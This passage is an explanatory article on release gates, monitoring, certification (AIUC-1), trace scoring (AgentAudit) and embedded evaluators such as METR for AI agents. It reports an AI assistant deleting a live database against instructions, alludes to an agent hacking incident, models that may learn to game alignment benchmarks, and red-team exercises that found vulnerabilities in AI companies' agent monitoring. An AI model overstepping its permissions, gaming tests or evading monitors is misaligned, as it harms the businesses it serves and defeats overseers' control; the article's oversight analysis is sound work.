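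Safety engineers already tie the permitted failure rate to the severity of the failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate by running an agent repeatedly, since it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. An operator therefore has to remove the agent's ability to cause the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues also mention an incident in which the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An account without permission to delete would have been a stronger safeguard than a better test score.

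They also make it a hard constraint that none of their safety measures gets worse. If the gate applies the same rule, a new version with more serious violations than the old one should fail, however many more requests it completes.

### After the release

An agent that passed in March may not be safe in June, because customers, products and software change. The shop needs a random sample of runs to estimate how often the agent breaks rules. It also needs alerts so that it can react quickly to particular events.

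Suppose an agent is allowed to issue refunds of up to 50 euros without approval. A colleague reviews 20 random refunds a day, or 140 a week, and if they find two violations in one week, every refund needs approval again. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.2 per cent would trigger this rule by chance in about 3 per cent of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the rate rose to 3 per cent, the agent would trigger the rule in more than nine weeks out of ten. Triggering the rule after a single violation would make smaller increases easier to detect, but it would also restrict an agent with the 0.2 per cent rate in about a quarter of weeks.

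Sampling is too slow for the most serious events, so software checks every run for those. The shop decides the response to each one in advance:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An unapproved payment above 200 euros | Switch off the refund tool |
| A payment with no matching log entry | Require approval for every refund until someone explains it |
| Two violations in a week's sample | Require approval for every refund |
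| The day's model budget runs out | Send new requests to staff |
| A new model, tool or policy | Require approval for every refund until the agent passes again |

How much to retest depends on the change. A new model can affect everything the agent does, so the shop repeats all the approval tests. For a new version of the refund tool, it first tests the tool alone and then repeats the requests that use it. If the shop shortens its 30-day refund limit to 14 days, it has to correct the expected answers before testing, because the agent should now refuse a refund for a kettle that arrived 20 days ago. The supplier may also change the model without the shop noticing. Running the same 30 requests every night can reveal a large change in behaviour, but not a small one.

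The agent must pass the relevant approval checks again before the shop lifts its restrictions. A week without incidents isn't enough. The decision should be made by someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the saved review time. The shop should also practise stopping the agent, including handling a payment that is already under way.

Monitoring systems also need to be tested. METR, the independent evaluator, lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The shop can run a similar test on a copy of its systems by planting a late refund and a payment without a log entry, then timing how long someone takes to respond.

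### Certification under AIUC-1

So far the shop has written the tests, set the thresholds and judged the results. A customer or insurer may reasonably want someone else's opinion.

AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying AI agents. It has more than 50 safeguards in six domains, with third-party testing every quarter and certification every year, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the consortium behind the standard. Quarterly tests suit agents better than a single check at launch, although an agent can change several times within a quarter. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists accountability as one of the standard's principles and says it includes audit trails, logging and human oversight for all of an agent's actions.

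*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a certification that combines adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, with a structured audit of the company's governance, policies and operational controls. BSI carries out the audit and offers it to companies that want a certificate, so the company under review is the auditor's customer. This is common in certification, but it gives auditors a reason not to be too demanding.

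A certificate alone gives a buyer little to judge an agent by. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an unsigned reference page, reports that the certification of the automation company UiPath covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. That number means little unless the buyer knows how much the scenarios differ and how many the agent failed. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should ask for the test results and check which version of the agent they cover.

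### AgentAudit's trust score

An outside auditor could also score the agent's traces. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that does this after a run has finished. Ten modules give scores from 0 to 100 for things such as the plan, the choice of tools, resistance to attacks and whether the final message agrees with the tool results. The software combines these scores in a weighted average called the Composite Trust Score. Another module labels the agent's behaviour, using "safe by incompetence" for agents that avoid an attack only because they failed to understand the task. This label is useful because an idle agent can pass a safety test.

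Nag and colleagues recognise that nine good scores can hide a very low one, so the software caps an agent's total for a task at 30 if it scores 29.9 or lower for security, faithfulness to tool results or execution integrity. An agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get 30 instead of 92. But averaging over tasks weakens the cap's effect. An agent with eight perfect task scores and one capped at 30 still averages 92. An organisation that uses the software should therefore look at the lowest score as well as the mean.

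The published results are too limited to support a release decision. Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, and mean scores ranged from 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 95.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. One of the five models also judged all five, including itself. The scoring weights are default values that nobody has calibrated against real outcomes. The work came out of an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and the code is public.

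Whoever runs AgentAudit pays for the judge model and receives the report, so if the shop runs it, the shop can keep a bad score private. AgentAudit provides outside assurance only when an auditor runs it on traces that the auditor selected.

### Assessing models before their release

A certificate for a finished product can't cover the risks from powerful models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. METR works on these risks. In October 2026, it published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI and can no longer reliably direct or stop it.

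Assessments of this kind need far more access than a product test does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Anthropic had also joined the White House accord, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

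For the first results, METR kept a team inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with a workload of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It has other funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

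According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and indicate whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they could not learn from a certificate alone.

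*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't properly independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties are a weakness, but they haven't kept METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator can publish a disagreement and still have no power to stop a release.

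Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower assessment, a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests by Transluce staff working on site. It is one of several such projects, since OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

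### Objections to governing by measurement

The thresholds are arbitrary because they depend on the shop's choice of 3,000 euros as its acceptable loss. If it had chosen 6,000, every acceptable violation rate would have doubled. A written figure is still much easier to challenge than an unwritten judgement that the agent "seems ready", which is no less arbitrary, because a manager or auditor can dispute the figure and work out what a different one would change.

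This reply is weaker for risks that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI developers before the science is ready. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Even the threshold Anthropic wrote for itself left room for METR to disagree about whether the models had crossed it. In such cases a threshold is useful mainly as a point at which people must stop and examine the evidence, and Cotra is right that outsiders need to see that evidence too.

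A second objection is that a pass gives companies an excuse to deploy too early. A team under pressure can keep submitting new versions until one passes by luck. If ten versions all have a violation rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The shop should record every attempt and show the failures to whoever approves the release. A pass should also apply only to the mode the agent was tested for, and lapse when the agent changes.

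A gate can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. Still, the point about timing applies to small companies too. If the shop's developers try out an unfinished agent on the real payment system, the agent can lose money before anyone has tested it. The first gate should therefore come before the agent gets access to anything real.

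The third objection is that audits check paperwork. A company can have a good written procedure for approving refunds while an employee approves every refund without reading it. Some outside reviews do rest on documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR expects later reviews to have different terms. Zeltser, a security executive, observes that a new certification takes several cycles to settle, as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask, and that AIUC-1 is just starting this process.

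A document review can still find a missing rule or an approval that nobody is responsible for, but an auditor has to test the controls to find out whether they work. For the shop, the auditor would choose payments from the bank's records, reconstruct the runs behind them and plant faulty refunds in the approval queue. People found the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions. An auditor should therefore also ask which past findings delayed or changed a release.

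Even a well-run gate may not reduce harm. AgentAudit's scores rank models on test tasks, and METR's assessments estimate risks inside a company. Neither shows that agents required to pass a gate cause fewer incidents than similar agents without one. A direct test would compare the two groups in real use, but few companies would knowingly give an agent that failed the gate access to customers' money.

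The shop can test part of the claim safely by having two versions of the agent, one that passed the gate and one that failed, propose refunds on real requests without paying them. Staff then count the rule violations without knowing which version made each proposal. If the true violation rates are 0.5 and 1 per cent, about 4,700 proposals from each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the shop could collect that many within a month. If the version that failed breaks no more rules than the one that passed, the shop should redesign the gate.
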